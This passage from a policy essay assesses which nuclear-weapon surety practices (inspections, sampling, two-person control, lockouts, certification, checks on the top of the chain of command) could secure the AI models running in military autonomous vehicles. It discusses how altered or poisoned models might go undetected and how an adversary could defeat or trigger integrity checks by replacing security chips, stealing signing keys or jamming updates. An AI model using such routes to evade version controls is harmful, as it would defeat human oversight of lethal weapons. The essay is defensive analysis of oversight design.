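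Separation may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it allows frequent updates without weakening every control on the weapon. It limits the damage a bad model can do, but a military still has to test how often the model mistakes one object for another.

### Seals and inspections

Inspectors can examine nuclear weapons closely because there are relatively few of them, they are kept at known sites, and their contents do not change unless somebody opens them. Automated vehicles meet none of these conditions. A vehicle can receive a new model by radio while every seal on its computer stays intact. Seals still help protect the security chip and its connections, since a person who replaces the chip could defeat the automatic check.

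Aarne and Petrie recommend similar precautions for the factories that would make security hardware for AI chips. Workers would ship components between factories in tamper-evident packaging. Each buyer would receive a random selection of finished devices, so a saboteur who compromised a batch could not direct it to a particular buyer. A military could also assign computers to vehicles at random, so nobody at the factory would know which unit would receive a given chip.

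Inspecting a random sample is much less work than inspecting every vehicle, but it often misses rare alterations. Suppose k vehicles in a fleet of N have an altered model. The chance that a random sample contains none of them is the product of one fraction for each vehicle in the sample:

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − k − 2)/(N − 2) × …

If ten vehicles in a fleet of 1,000 carry altered models, the chance that a random sample misses all ten is 990/1,000 × 989/999 and so on, with one fraction for each vehicle inspected. Inspectors need to examine about 258 vehicles to bring that chance below 5 percent, which gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered model. If only one vehicle is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of the fleet inspected, so they need to examine 950.

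The table also shows the work involved if a two-person team needs two hours for each vehicle:

| Altered vehicles in a fleet of 1,000 | Sample for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one | Team-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 58 |
| 10 | 258 | 516 |
| 5 | 450 | 900 |
| 1 | 950 | 1,900 |

A team has about 280 working hours in seven weeks. Two teams could examine 258 vehicles before the next leading model appeared, but examining 950 would take seven teams. These figures assume that the sample is random and that inspectors recognize every altered model they examine. If a unit chooses which vehicles to present, or if the altered ones are all deployed abroad, the chance of finding them could be close to zero.

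Sampling is a poor way to find a few wrong models. An automatic check can examine every vehicle each time it starts, and if the check works, it will find a single altered file among 1,000. But a fault or a successful attack might make the check falsely report a match on many vehicles at once, and more checks of the same kind would repeat the error.

Physical inspections are good at finding this type of failure. If a faulty security chip causes 100 of the 1,000 vehicles to report the wrong version, inspectors who read the memory with their own equipment need to check only 29 vehicles for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A military could therefore check every vehicle automatically and use small, unannounced inspections to test whether the automatic check works. Neither method is likely to find a single vehicle whose chip someone has skilfully replaced. To guard against that, the military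 would have to rely on seals and on limiting who can reach the computer.

Larger fleets do not make sampling much harder. If 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 vehicles had altered models, a sample of about 298 would be enough, compared with 258 for a fleet of 1,000. The objection that AI systems are too numerous for nuclear methods therefore applies less to sampling than to practices that require people to handle every item.

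### Staff reliability checks

The military screens everyone who handles nuclear weapons and applies two-person control to their work. For AI models, the equivalent group would include people who hold signing keys, load models, write standing instructions or maintain the approved list. A military could apply both measures to this group, because it is small and most of its members' actions are easy to define. For example, a second person can confirm that a colleague is signing the manifest that the verifier approved.

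Personnel screening and the two-person rule transfer less well to the people who make the model. A commercial model may depend on thousands of engineers, data workers and writers of public text, many of them in other countries. Screening them all is impossible, and a partner might not notice sabotage, because someone who adds a few hundred harmful training examples may appear to be doing ordinary work. It is therefore sensible to assume that an untrustworthy person may have influenced the model, and to rely more on independent testing and limits on weapon release.

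Staff also need a safe way to report problems, since Air Force commanders sometimes punished people who reported their own mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for technical staff to dissent on safety. A representative would argue the case so that the staff member could remain anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. This would also suit a technician who finds, shortly before an operation, that a unit is running an unapproved model.

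Reliability checks therefore transfer to the people who approve and install models, but not to everyone who contributes to making them.

### Lockout when a check fails

Nuclear software stops all critical signals when an integrity check fails. The Air Force can accept this because it generally classes a signal that fails to ready a weapon as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. The United States also has many other nuclear weapons and has not needed to use one since 1945. But a conventional air-defense system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so if a false mismatch disables it, the people it protects may die.

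*Demonstrating Restraint* raises this problem for what it calls active shields, weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. An enemy could keep the shields locked by making it appear that no attack was under way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* makes a similar objection to weapons that can refuse orders they classify as unlawful. An enemy could disguise artillery as civilian buildings so that the weapons would refuse a lawful order to attack it.

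These objections are strong against weapons that have to interpret the battlefield before they unlock. A version check is less vulnerable to deception, because disguising a cannon as a house does not change the hash of a file inside a drone. But an enemy could trigger a lockout by other means, such as damaging stored files, stealing the key that withdraws approval, or jamming updates until a version expires.

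Random faults would be manageable. If one check in 10,000 gave a false mismatch, and 1,000 vehicles each ran two checks a day, the fleet would have one false lockout about every five days. An attack is more serious because it can affect many vehicles at the same moment. A design should therefore limit what an outsider can trigger, and several rules would help:

- The vehicle runs its full check before a mission, when a crew can still correct a fault, and uses only brief checks during combat.
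- Only a measurement inside the vehicle or a properly signed order can cause a lockout.
- A failed check blocks the weapon but leaves the vehicle able to move, communicate and return to base.
- The vehicle keeps a protected copy of an earlier approved model and loads it if the current one fails.

The right response also depends on the weapon. Burak Oktenli argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack and a munition circling near civilians need different rules for regaining permission to fire. He also wants testers to attack the permission system, for example with pulses of jamming, and record when the weapon loses and regains that permission. A military could test its version lockouts the same way.

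Some commanders will want an override, which is reasonable for a defensive system, but a code that every operator knows would repeat the Minuteman problem. The system could require two people to use the override, limit each use to a few hours and send a record to someone outside the unit. If a unit uses the override every week, either the check is faulty or crews are ignoring it, and both possibilities need investigation.

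Automatic lockout transfers only in part. A military can lock an offensive drone when its model fails a check, but for a defensive system it may be safer to load an earlier model and alert the operator.

### The cost of certification

A military can spread the cost of certifying a model across every vehicle that runs it. This partly answers the reasonable objection that nuclear surety is too expensive for ordinary weapons. The costs of nuclear surety fall on a small number of extremely destructive devices, whereas a military may buy thousands of cheap drones that each last for one flight. A $10 million examination would add $10,000 to the cost of each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000, but only $100 in a fleet of 100,000. The savings disappear if the force has dozens of different models or replaces each one every few weeks.

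Limiting certification to systems that need it would also reduce the cost. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for military systems that depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks particular to AI, and in which it contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force. These criteria would cover a program that recommends targets to a human commander, even though it cannot fire anything, but not an unarmed supply truck.

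Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Nonproliferation inspections expanded from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A military could likewise begin by certifying the models in its armed autonomous vehicles and add advisory software later. However, officials may treat the first version as sufficient until it fails, as happened with the early inspections that missed secret facilities.

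### The limit at the top of the chain of command

Nuclear codes protect the president's authority against subordinates, thieves and allies, but they do not restrain the president, whose authenticated order supplies the permission the locks require. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes in a footnote that PALs constrain whether an individual can launch a weapon, not whether the military as a whole can.

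Version certification would have the same limit. It could stop a drone unit from installing its own model, but it could not stop a head of government who controlled the approval process from ordering a new one. It might even strengthen that leader. A human force carries out an unlawful order only if many people obey it, and some may refuse. If the leader can get approval for a model that never refuses, strict version control ensures that every vehicle runs it. The hardware guarantees that Aarne and Petrie suggest for civilian control would likewise support only whoever had the authority to change the rules.

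One remedy would be to give a key to someone outside the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have legal authority from Congress, although the proposal concerns developing advanced AI, not commanding weapons. Congress could hardly examine hundreds of routine updates a year, but it could require its own approval for a few changes, such as removing a requirement for human consent or allowing armed vehicles to operate within the United States. Technical design cannot settle whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict a president's command of the armed forces in this way.

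Existing laws on the use of force may not fill the gap. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who begins hostilities without authorization to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end them within 60 days. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that presidents have argued that some air strikes did not count as hostilities. An earlier reform bill would have applied to combat operations that involved service members and that lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An attack by automated weapons might involve no service members in combat and finish in a day. The paper suggests that new legislation could require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state.

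Future leaders could also remove restraints that the current leader accepts, which makes those restraints less reassuring to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a simple model in which a rival must either fight now, with a loss of c, or trust a restrained government that has a probability p of later becoming aggressive. If that aggression would mean a loss of V, the rival has reason to hold back only while p is no greater than c/V. For example, if the loss from being attacked later would be ten times the loss from fighting now, the rival will hold back only if it puts the chance of such a change at 10 percent or less. A lock that any future president could remove with one signature would do little to lower that estimate.

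| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for AI models | Condition that made it work | Does the condition hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split authority | Two organizations must sign each release | The second party can refuse and has time to judge | Only with few releases and real independence | Transfers, but does not restrain a leader who controls both signatories |
| Authenticated orders | Signed orders to change models | The receiver can verify the order alone, and the secrets stay secret | Yes, if the signing keys are safe | Transfers almost unchanged |
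| Independent verifier with secret tests | Outside examiners with tests that developers never see | Examiners can read the program and have enough time | No for reading weights; time is short | Independence and secrecy transfer; source-code audit does not |
| Certified-versions list | Signed list of approved configurations | Items change slowly and keep their identity | Hashes establish identity, but changes are frequent | Transfers with automatic updates and a full inventory |
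| Separate critical software | A small release program controls the weapon | Critical software needs no input from changing software | Not for target recognition | Transfers for limits on place, time, number of shots and consent |
| Seals and inspections | Sealed computers and random physical checks | Few items, at known sites, with stable contents | Mostly no | Transfers as a test of automatic checks |
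| Staff reliability checks | Screening and two-person control | Few people have access, and a partner can see a wrong act | For key holders and installers, but not for model makers | Transfers in part |
| Lockout after a failed check | Block the weapon or load an earlier model | A weapon that does not fire is the safer outcome | Often not in conventional combat | Transfers in part, depending on the weapon |
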